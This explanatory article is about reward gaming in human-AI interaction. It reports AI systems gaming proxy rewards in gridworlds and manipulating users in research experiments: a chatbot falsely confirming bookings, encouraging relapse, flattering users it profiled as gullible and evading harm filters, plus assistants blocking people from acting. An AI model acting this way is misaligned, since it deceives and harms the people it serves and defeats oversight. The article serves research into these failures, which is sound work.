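# Learning human utilities to avoid reward gaming in human-AI interaction

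## What are proxy rewards, human utilities and reward gaming?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. When the system works with people, the score usually stands in for whether they got what they wanted, which nobody can measure directly. Common stand-ins are clicks, watch time, approval ratings and task points. A system can often raise these without helping anyone, and because people are part of the world it acts on, it can sometimes raise them by manipulating people. One proposed remedy is to have the system learn what people want and pursue that instead.

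### Wants, feedback and proxies

Suppose a household robot looks after Ruth's kitchen. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including which pans are dirty, which food in the fridge is going off, where the robot is, and what Ruth believes about all this. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a given state, such as washing a pan or messaging Ruth. A *reward* is the number that the training process assigns after an action. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high total reward.

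Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. R doesn't have to depend on what Ruth wants. If her approval raises the reward, training favors whatever robot behavior gets her approval.

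People often conflate three things when they talk about what an AI system "optimises". Ruth's *utility function* ranks outcomes by how much she wants them: safe food, clean pans, her grandmother's bowl in one piece, a kitchen she can still cook in herself. She has never written it down and probably couldn't. Her *feedback* is what she gives the robot's makers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on her phone each evening. The *proxy reward* is the number the makers compute from that feedback, such as the count of thumbs-up in a week. Errors can enter when Ruth gives feedback or when the makers turn it into a reward. Ruth cannot see behind the fridge, so her feedback omits things she would care about. The makers may also count an unanswered evening as approval, which makes the proxy wrong even when Ruth is honest and well informed.

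In experiments, researchers can write down both the proxy and the real goal and compare them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in a set of small test worlds built at DeepMind. Each world has a reward function R, which the system observes, and a hidden performance function R\*, which captures what the designers actually want. Outside the laboratory, nobody has R\* written down. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the same symbol for a person's true experienced well-being over a whole course of interaction, which a system can only estimate imperfectly from behaviour, feedback and language.

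Suppose training produces three policies for Ruth's robot. The numbers are invented, and a utility of zero corresponds to the kitchen as it would be without a robot.

| Policy | What the robot does | Proxy: thumbs-up per week | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Washes everything, throws out spoiled food, reports the plate it broke | 5 | +8 |
| Half-done | Washes half the pans and leaves the rest in the sink | 2 | +3 |
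| Cover-up | Wipes the visible surfaces, pushes dirty pans and spoiled food into cupboards, reports that all is done | 7 | −4 |

Searching for the policy with the highest proxy reward leads to Cover-up, which is the worst of the three for Ruth and worse than having no robot. The proxy does correctly rank Thorough above Half-done, so makers who had seen only those two policies would have had decent grounds for trusting it. It fails on a policy they did not think of, and a search for high reward tends to find such policies.

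### Reward gaming

*Reward gaming* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the intended goal unserved or harmed. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking. Leike and colleagues describe it as exploiting an unintended loophole in the reward specification to get more reward than deserved. They think such loopholes are hard to avoid, since it is nearly impossible to write an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex task in the real world. (A later theorem makes a version of this point exact.)

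The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that its researchers trained on the game, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The system instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

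Leike and colleagues reduced this to a grid of a few cells. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and a hidden performance function counts its net clockwise progress around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as sailing laps, so the reward function doesn't favor laps. In another of their worlds, a robot waters tomatoes and earns points for each tomato that *looks* watered. One cell holds a bucket, and with the bucket over its head the robot sees no dry tomatoes, so its reward reaches the maximum while the plants dry out.

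Language models show similar behaviour in these worlds, though not every case is clearly reward gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four models without saying what the task was. In the tomato world GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. Its failure in the boat race was clumsier than the one in the lagoon, because it got stuck stepping on and off a single tile, which earned little even of the *visible* reward. It scored 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed proper laps and scored 24.07.

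The models might simply not have known what to do. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached with no instructions. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main cause, though a 31-point rise from one added instruction suggests that it was a fair part of the cause. When they trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward grew, which is harder to attribute to ambiguity.

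### When the reward comes from a person

The boat race and the tomato patch involve no people, and the flaw is in the layout of a track or in a sensor. Ruth's kitchen is different because Ruth is both the source of the reward and part of the environment. Her beliefs, moods and abilities belong to the state and respond to the robot's actions. The Cover-up policy earns its seven thumbs-up by changing what Ruth believes about the kitchen. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states that training a system to maximise a reward signal gives it an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means possible. When the source is a person, there are two broad ways to do this.

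*Manipulation* means changing a person's beliefs, wants or feedback, in ways they would not endorse, because doing so raises the reward. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that helps people book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. During training, the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the trip, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A language model played the users, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often real customers would encounter it.

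Researchers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that existing notions use different combinations of four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it acts with something like intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The definition above uses the incentive and what the person would endorse. It does not require the chatbot to have a plan; it is enough that training kept the behaviour because it scored well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead counts influence as manipulation when it deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Both definitions cover the lie about the booking, but they can give different results for a video feed that slowly shifts someone's tastes towards whatever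 keeps them watching. Under the definition above, this is manipulation if the viewer would object to the shift, whether or not the feed bypassed their reasoning.

*Constraint* means removing or blocking actions that a person could have taken, because doing so raises the reward. A footnote in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a small, clear example. The researchers trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a world modelled on Minecraft, without showing it the plan. A correct block earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, no matter who placed it. With a standard training algorithm, the assistant learned to build next to nothing, because so much of the shared reward depended on the player's actions. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain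 by preventing the player from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

There is no record of this happening in that experiment, where the change only raised the assistant's share of the house from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. The warning follows from how the reward is calculated, and it also applies to Ruth's kitchen. If the makers reward the robot for each pan it washes, it misses a point whenever Ruth washes one herself. Its total goes up if she cannot reach the sink, even if her beliefs and wants stay the same.

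### From written rewards to learned ones

These worries predate the systems that could cause them. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, considered how to make very capable machines safe. He had no faith in written laws of robotics because he imagined a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes, as a lawyer would. He proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. People's happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour, and their unhappiness would discourage it. He did notice one danger, which was that a machine maximising *average* happiness might get more reward when unhappy people died.

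Marcus Hutter pointed to a more general problem. He is known for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises its total future reward in any computable environment, which no real computer could run in full. In his 2005 book on AIXI, in a passage that also appears in the chapter *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he remarked briefly that a clever enough agent could earn more reward by threatening the human "teachers" who hand it out, or by manipulating them psychologically. He added that this was not specific to AIXI, since any intelligence superior to humans could do it. His survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still listed the manipulation of teachers among social questions, many of which he described as essentially unexplored.

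That same year Hibbard withdrew his own proposal. Critics had claimed that his machine would fool its own happiness detector by tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) rejects that claim but admits a different mistake, for which Hibbard credits Hutter and a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. The machine could modify people so that they became easier to satisfy. This objection is more troubling because a better detector would not answer it, since the people really would be satisfied. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a robot that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not. Hibbard proposed judging future outcomes by the values people hold now, so that the machine gains nothing by altering them later. Because this risks tying the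 machine to values that people have since outgrown, he wanted the machine to relearn them periodically.

Meanwhile, practical work was moving away from hand-written rewards. In its boat-race post, OpenAI suggested having a system imitate human demonstrations or having people rate its attempts, and guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a large literature since then on learning reward functions, including methods that fit them to human comparisons and methods in which the system chooses what to ask people.

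The most widely used version is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers apply to language models already trained on large amounts of text. They first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, the *learned reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r. A common choice is to assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores then give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. Training adjusts r to make the rankings people gave as likely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher on r, with a penalty for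 moving too far from where it started.

In terms of the kitchen example, the rankings are the feedback and r is the proxy. The pipeline still doesn't measure what users want directly, and r is only as good as the raters' judgement of the answers. Laidlaw and colleagues call this pipeline the dominant paradigm for training general assistants, but object that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers and that the method treats the person as an outside source of feedback. They favour assistance games, in which the person is a second player in the same environment and the assistant shares the person's goal but has to work out what it is. Developers of reasoning models instead rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which are checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Çağatan and Zhao note that these models introduce new and subtler forms of gaming. Verifiable rewards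 also require tasks with answers a program can recognise, and no program can yet check whether Ruth's kitchen is the way she wants it.

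## Why does an AI system gain from manipulating the people who reward it?

An ordinary Markov decision process can describe how Ruth's robot earned its thumbs-up by hiding the dirty pans, since that changed only what she believed. The model is harder to apply when a system changes what a person *wants*, because it has a single reward function R. Once Ruth's wants have changed, it is unclear whether R should reflect what she wanted before or what she wants now.

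### Reward functions that change with the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which a person's reward function can change. It has the same states S and actions A as an ordinary Markov decision process, plus a set Θ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ covers everything inside the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event might score 10 with Ruth today and −5 with her next month. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. Because the next θ depends on a, the system's actions can change the reward function that will score its later actions.

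Someone still has to choose which reward function scores which step. One natural choice is *real-time reward*, where the person as they are at step t scores step t. Over a horizon of H steps, the total is

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which training adds up reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this total, since each click reflects the user's frame of mind at the time. The total has no term for how the person's cognitive state, θ, came about. If people are easier to please in some cognitive states than in others, moving a person into one of those states is another way to increase the total.

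Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step and the person's judgements develop as they would have anyway. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution over sequences of θ than the inaction policy does. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition ignores intention and counts side effects, so it may well cover a tutoring program that leaves pupils keener on algebra, which few people would call manipulation. Applying it also requires estimating what the person would have been like without the system, which is hard when they have scrolled the same feed every day for ten years.

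### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a man called Bob. At each step a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob starts out disliking this material and scores the first exposure at −100. From then on he is a believer, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the total over H steps is

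−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The total reward is −100 for one step, 0 for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. Carroll and colleagues find that for any horizon longer than two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time earns the highest real-time reward. At the start, Bob would have wanted the system never to do this, *even if he were to become a believer*. His objection lowers the total only at the first step, and his later approval soon outweighs it.

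Carroll and colleagues address the objection that the example's numbers were chosen to produce its result. If Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, the objection goes, he should have scored the first exposure at −10,000, or low enough that the plan would no longer increase total reward over the horizon in question. They answer that this lets one version of Bob vote strategically against the other. The believer could raise his own scores until exposure raised total reward again, and the scores would never settle.

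A blunter reply is that converting Bob is right if the believer's satisfaction is genuine and great enough. This assumes that satisfaction can be added up across time, and that a point of it is worth the same before and after Bob's conversion. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The reply also requires accurate scores, but what a system learns from clicks and ratings mixes Bob's preferences with his biases and passing moods.

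The example doesn't show that influence is always bad, though. Carroll and colleagues describe a second case with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana off the couch. Diana doesn't want nudging while she is tired, and is glad of it once she has energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would hesitate over Diana, so the difference must lie in something the rewards and transitions leave out. (Which version of a person a system should serve, and whether it should instead hold their wants where it found them, is a problem of its own.)

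### Long horizons, and why short ones are no cure

Bob's case might look like an artefact of three round numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. Their theorem covers finite settings without chance, with two cognitive states: a starting one, θ₀, and an influenced one, θ₁. The person moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, in the long run, when the system follows policy π starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s′ the state right after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

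r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then, once the horizon is long enough, real-time reward creates an influence incentive. In words, if the system can collect more per step from the influenced person than it could ever collect from the uninfluenced one, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon influences the person.

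The proof rests on the fact that the switch costs a fixed amount while the benefit keeps growing. Suppose that the best policy without influence averages 5 points a step, that an influenced person yields 6, and that bringing about the change costs 1,000 points. After h steps the influencing policy has about 6h − 1,000 points and the other has 5h, so influence wins after roughly a thousand steps. A cost of a million would only postpone this. Since a finite setting has finitely many deterministic policies to beat, some horizon is long enough to beat them all. The condition mentions neither the size of the cost nor what the person thinks of the change beforehand. (Bob himself falls outside the theorem, because doing nothing brings him back, but the same arithmetic drives his case.)

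A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence but can also make a system ignore delayed harm. The theorem seems to support short horizons, and some researchers have argued for keeping systems short-sighted for this reason. A system cannot learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion if its training only adds up rewards over three steps. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement immediately but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers the rewards from then on. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait because it ignores those later rewards, while one that plans further ahead picks the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded.

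Lengthening the horizon can solve one problem and create another. In a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender with a longer horizon stops serving clickbait but becomes able to build addictive habits, which take many steps to form. They also work through a numerical case in which the system gains from influencing the person only at intermediate horizons. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off.

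| Horizon (steps) | Total if the system never influences | Total if it influences | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | No influence |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | No influence |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | No influence |

A designer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no problem at either. In another example, which is admittedly contrived, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. When several kinds of influence are available, each may become worthwhile at a different horizon, so no horizon is guaranteed to prevent them all.

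Ratings given after the rater has seen the answer, as in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, can be even worse. If the answer has already changed the rater's mind, the rater scores it by their new views. In Bob's case, this makes influence optimal even when the system plans only one step ahead.

### Training a chatbot on what users like

The argument so far concerns *optimal* policies, but a real training run tries only a tiny share of the possible policies, so a safety-trained language model might never find the manipulative ones. Williams and colleagues tested this by training such a model on user feedback. Companies have good reasons to do the same, because the feedback is free, tracks commercial goals and allows personalisation.

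The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each round, the current version of the model talked with simulated users, and a second language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. To simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pool of about 128,000 conversation openings, which covered four kinds of task.

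The booking task from the previous section, with its hidden error messages, was one of the four tasks. In the therapy task, users describe a temptation such as drinking, theft or violence, and the users the researchers call *gameable* give high ratings when the chatbot encourages it. In the advice task, users are unsure whether to do something risky. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, which raises their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In the politics task, users ask leading questions and like it when the chatbot agrees with them.

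| Task | What tends to raise the rating | Mean rating before training | After training on that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy, all users gameable | Encouraging what the user is tempted to do | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | Hiding that the booking failed | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | Getting the user to take the risk | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | 6.76 | 9.62 |

At first the model behaved well, apart from some bad advice in the third task. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. A chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose asked about taking a small hit before a critic's visit, and the chatbot called it a great idea. When a transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of an anti-rejection drug, the chatbot suggested a little break and congratulated the patient afterwards. Some of what the model learned carried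 over to other tasks. The model trained only on advice scored 7.68 on booking, where it consistently lied about the outcome. Harmful behaviour grew in the same way when the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the version with 27 billion parameters.

This shows that the training caused the behaviour, because the researchers compared the same model before and after training and changed nothing else. It tests the theory about Bob less directly, because in three of the tasks the chatbot exploits what users already like or cannot see. Only the advice task resembles Bob's situation, since there the chatbot gains by steering the user into an experience that changes how they judge it later. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

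The experiments also did not test the theorem about long horizons. Conversations in the main experiments lasted one or two turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harm did not increase much over the short runs. The manipulation in these experiments is therefore short-sighted, closer to clickbait than to the slow conversion of Bob.

### Picking out the vulnerable users

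Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their drinking wants it to encourage them to drink, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users *non-gameable*, meaning that they rated honest help more highly. The chatbot also received short notes on each user, as chatbots with a memory feature do. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot's advice, while the notes on the others suggested that they were independent.

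Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat those users differently. In one example, two copies of a restaurant owner called Mateo have shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. Both copies send the same message, and only the character traits in the notes differ. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing up to his anger and offered to help him look for its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

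A model trained only with gameable users scored 1.42 with non-gameable users, who strongly disliked having their worst ideas praised. Flattering everyone would therefore have earned low ratings from most of the mixed population, where only 2 percent of users were gameable. The model trained on that population had to tell the two groups apart to raise its rating from 6.79 to 7.14 with non-gameable users and from 4.30 to 6.50 with gameable ones.

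Notes that nearly label a user as gullible make gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried weaker clues, this time with half the users gameable. They replaced the trait with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. They also removed the notes. Even when the opening messages differed only subtly or were identical, the model could use a second turn of conversation to identify the gameable users. It made more mistakes without the notes, behaving harmfully in about 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others. Nobody has shown that such faint clues would be enough if only 2 percent of users were gameable, when a wrong guess is much more likely.

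Paid raters are somewhat better protected from manipulation than users whose feedback trains a chatbot. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that trains on its own users' feedback and remembers their past conversations can learn what works on each of them.

The researchers also read the private scratchpad of a model trained with 10 percent gameable users. With a gameable user called Pedro, who was using methamphetamine to get through his work, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. It planned to leave out the drug's harms, and also wrote that helping him feel worthy was its duty as a therapist. Some of this looks like strategy, but Williams and colleagues were more struck by how far the reasoning went to justify whatever training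 had rewarded, which they call motivated reasoning. A developer reading a model's reasoning to catch manipulation might find a sincere-sounding argument for it.

### Fixes that failed or backfired

Developers would not normally train on raw user feedback without safeguards. Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, but both worked less well than the researchers had expected.

The first attempted remedy was to keep teaching safe behaviour by mixing existing collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers into the training data. This was not particularly effective, even when these judgements made up as much as 75 percent of the data.

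The second safeguard was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and vetoed the harmful ones so that a user's thumbs-up could not reinforce them. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

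The booking task shows how a filter can make things worse. With the filter on, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but was unsure about reading so many subtitles. The booking system returned an error, and the chatbot, without mentioning it, agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user given a false confirmation finds out at the door, but one who has lost interest in the festival may never learn that anything went wrong. The filter model had access to the error message, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

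In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter failed for a different reason. The conversations that passed were much milder than the model's usual output, but the model still became harmful, seemingly because it was always trained on the best-rated of the borderline cases. This is a difficulty for any plan that relies on removing bad examples one at a time.

Standard tests mostly missed the manipulative behaviour. On a benchmark in which a model completes 400 sentence openings 25 times each, the original model produced at least one toxic completion for 12 percent of the openings. This rose to 18 percent after therapy training with only gameable users, but fell to 10 percent, slightly better than before training, when 2 percent of users were gameable. With safety data mixed in, it fell to 4 percent, although that model still encouraged users' addictions. Results followed a similar pattern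 on two sycophancy benchmarks, which measure how far a model bends its answers towards what the user seems to think. These tests include no users whose notes describe them as gullible, so they never trigger the behaviour. Testing the model on the kind of conversations it trained on works better, at least for blatant cases, but usually only the developer has those conversations.

### From simulated users to real ones

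Simulated users do what the prompt tells them to. In these experiments, the booking tool always fails and the risky choice always turns out pleasant in the short run, features that Williams and colleagues say are unrealistic. The evidence is patchier on how many real users reward bad behaviour, and how strongly.

The nearest thing to a direct test with people is a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues of reinforcement learning from human feedback with human evaluators. Williams and colleagues describe its concern as models learning to convince people that wrong answers are right, and say the user study found similar effects in lower-stakes settings. The study provides evidence about training, but the model could not profile the raters. It also covers only misleading people about whether an answer is correct, which is narrower than encouraging a relapse.

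Earlier work on sycophancy gives weaker evidence about its cause. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that language models tend to confirm what users already believe, with some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. But internet text is also full of people agreeing with each other, and Williams and colleagues think it remains unclear how much of the tendency was there before feedback training.

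Concern about recommender systems predates concern about chatbots. Williams and colleagues credit two groups, in 2022 and 2023, with showing empirically that recommenders can have incentives to influence their users in harmful ways. But Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether the recommenders now in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

Deployed chatbots show a suggestive pattern. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to seriously harm themselves or others had occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. In one case, the published screenshots looked much like their own model's output. But this is a correlation across a handful of companies, and such platforms may also attract lonelier users or put less work into safety. Outsiders can't rerun the training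 with user feedback removed to see what changes.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine Google DeepMind studies that tested whether Gemini 3 Pro can shift real people's beliefs and actions when someone tells it to. The studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal. In one condition, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent facts. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking with the model. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and faced two decisions with real consequences, one of them involving money.

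The model used manipulative techniques when prompted to, and it changed both people's beliefs and their behaviour. Since the goal came from the researchers' prompt, this doesn't show that training on feedback leads to manipulation. The result is still relevant because if people were hard to influence, a system would have little to gain from trying, and the influenced Bob would be only hypothetical. However, the measure of success counts every change of mind, including those that came from a fair argument.

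The results varied by topic and country, so a model that passes a test on British health questions may behave differently with Indian investors. How often the model used manipulative techniques also did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. This is a problem for filters like the one in the booking task, because they check what the chatbot writes and cannot measure its effect on the reader.

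## Why would an AI system restrict what people can do?

The robot can get more reward by keeping Ruth away from the sink, even if she sees exactly what it is doing and hates it, as long as her annoyance doesn't lower its reward. Restricting people can increase a system's reward in several ways, and in some of them nobody ever rewarded the system for blocking anyone.

### Credit for the system's own work

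Laidlaw and colleagues warn against rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks, because it can then score higher by keeping the person from building. Suppose a wall needs ten blocks and each correct block earns a point. Under a shared reward, the assistant gets 10 points whoever places the blocks. If only its own blocks count, it gets 6 points when the person places four, and 10 when it keeps the person away and builds the whole wall, a gain of 4. Even if guarding the doorway takes so much time that the assistant places only eight blocks before the session ends, it still gets 2 points more than it would by sharing the work, and the person is left with an unfinished wall.

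With a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by blocking a competent builder, and usually loses because two builders finish sooner. But if the person places wrong blocks and leaves them there, each one loses the pair a point, so the assistant can score higher by keeping that person away, even with a shared reward. Whether this is objectionable depends on whether the person wanted a finished house or wanted to spend time building, which the reward doesn't measure.

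The building game gives the player some protection against being blocked. The assistant cannot see the plan and has to work it out from what the player does, so if it blocks the player too early, it will guess wrong and lose points. The incentive to block the player should get stronger as the assistant learns what the player is building.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained eleven versions of their assistant on the own-block reward while looking for settings that worked. The simulated player placed or broke between 191 and 206 blocks alongside these assistants, compared with 200 when building alone, so the assistants hardly kept the player from working. In the worst run, the finished share of the house fell from about 71 to 62 percent. But that assistant's own work set the house back by 14 percent of the plan, so it was building badly and losing reward too.

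### A fixed picture of what someone enjoys

Sharing the reward is no help if the system can steer what the person comes to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues work through a case in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which players put onions into pots, three to a soup, and carry each finished soup to the counter on a plate. In their version, a robot's goal is to maximise the human player's reward. The player cares about the score but also has a favourite job, and a number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much they prefer onions to plates:

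R_θ = change in score + θ for each onion delivered + (1 − θ) for each plate delivered.

A completed dish adds 25 to the score. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each onion they deliver moves θ halfway towards 1 and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

Suppose θ starts at 0, so the player enjoys only plates, and the robot learns this and never updates it. The player wanders into a corner of the kitchen and decides to drop an onion into a pot on the way back because it takes little effort and helps the score. That one onion would move θ to 1/2. The player might then prefer to handle more onions and fewer plates, which is worse by their original tastes. So the robot has an incentive to block the player from reaching the pot or picking up the onion. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a system's incentive to keep a person's wants as they were when the system learned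 them.

A robot that keeps its picture of the player's tastes up to date still blocks the player, but from a different job. Each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can collect up to 3 points of enjoyment per dish, while one who loves plates collects 1. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts delivering onions. It has the same incentive if the whole game is scored by the player's tastes at the end.

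If θ starts at 0, the player's first three onions yield 0, 1/2 and 3/4 of a point. The total of 1.25 is already more than the single point for a plate, and later dishes yield almost 3. If the blockade loses the pair one finished dish, worth 26 points to a plate-lover, and they then work at the same pace, the robot recovers the loss after about fourteen dishes. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the loss is fixed and the benefit grows with the length of the game.

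Nobody trained this robot. The example also assumes that tastes shift very fast, and the enjoyment at stake is small next to the 25 points for a dish. But a system might learn such a tactic without seeing anyone use it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from which Carroll and colleagues borrowed the kitchen, proposes that a system trained on recordings of people playing together could combine pieces of their behaviour into ways of influencing a partner that appear in none of the recordings. In its harmless example, the system puts a plate on a counter near the human, who may then pick it up and serve the soup. A system would need much the same skill to restrict the human by putting the plate out of reach.

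### What the reward leaves out

In the Overcooked kitchen, the robot blocks the player to change what they do. A system can also take away people's freedom as a by-product, because that freedom uses up something the system needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete reward leads to this sort of loss.

In this model, the world is described by L attributes, and the person's utility U is continuous and increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a continuous function that also increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot change the world alone, so they give a robot a proxy for U that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. The robot then moves the world through possible states, increasing the proxy towards its highest attainable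 value.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose the proxy counts speed but omits people's freedom, and that freedom is still above its minimum. The robot could reduce people's freedom slightly, put the resources into speed and score higher, so the world has not yet reached a final state.

Hitting the floor may not be a disaster. The main theorem shows that it is when, for every utility level u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily low utility. That is, for any level u and any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, the person's utility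 ends up at or below u as long as an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Choosing the attributes more cleverly or using a different optimisation method doesn't help.

For a worked case, let U = ln(speed) + ln(freedom), let speed and freedom add up to 10, and give the robot a proxy that counts only speed. (With both quantities on a logarithmic scale, this example meets the theorem's condition.)

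| Speed | Freedom | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
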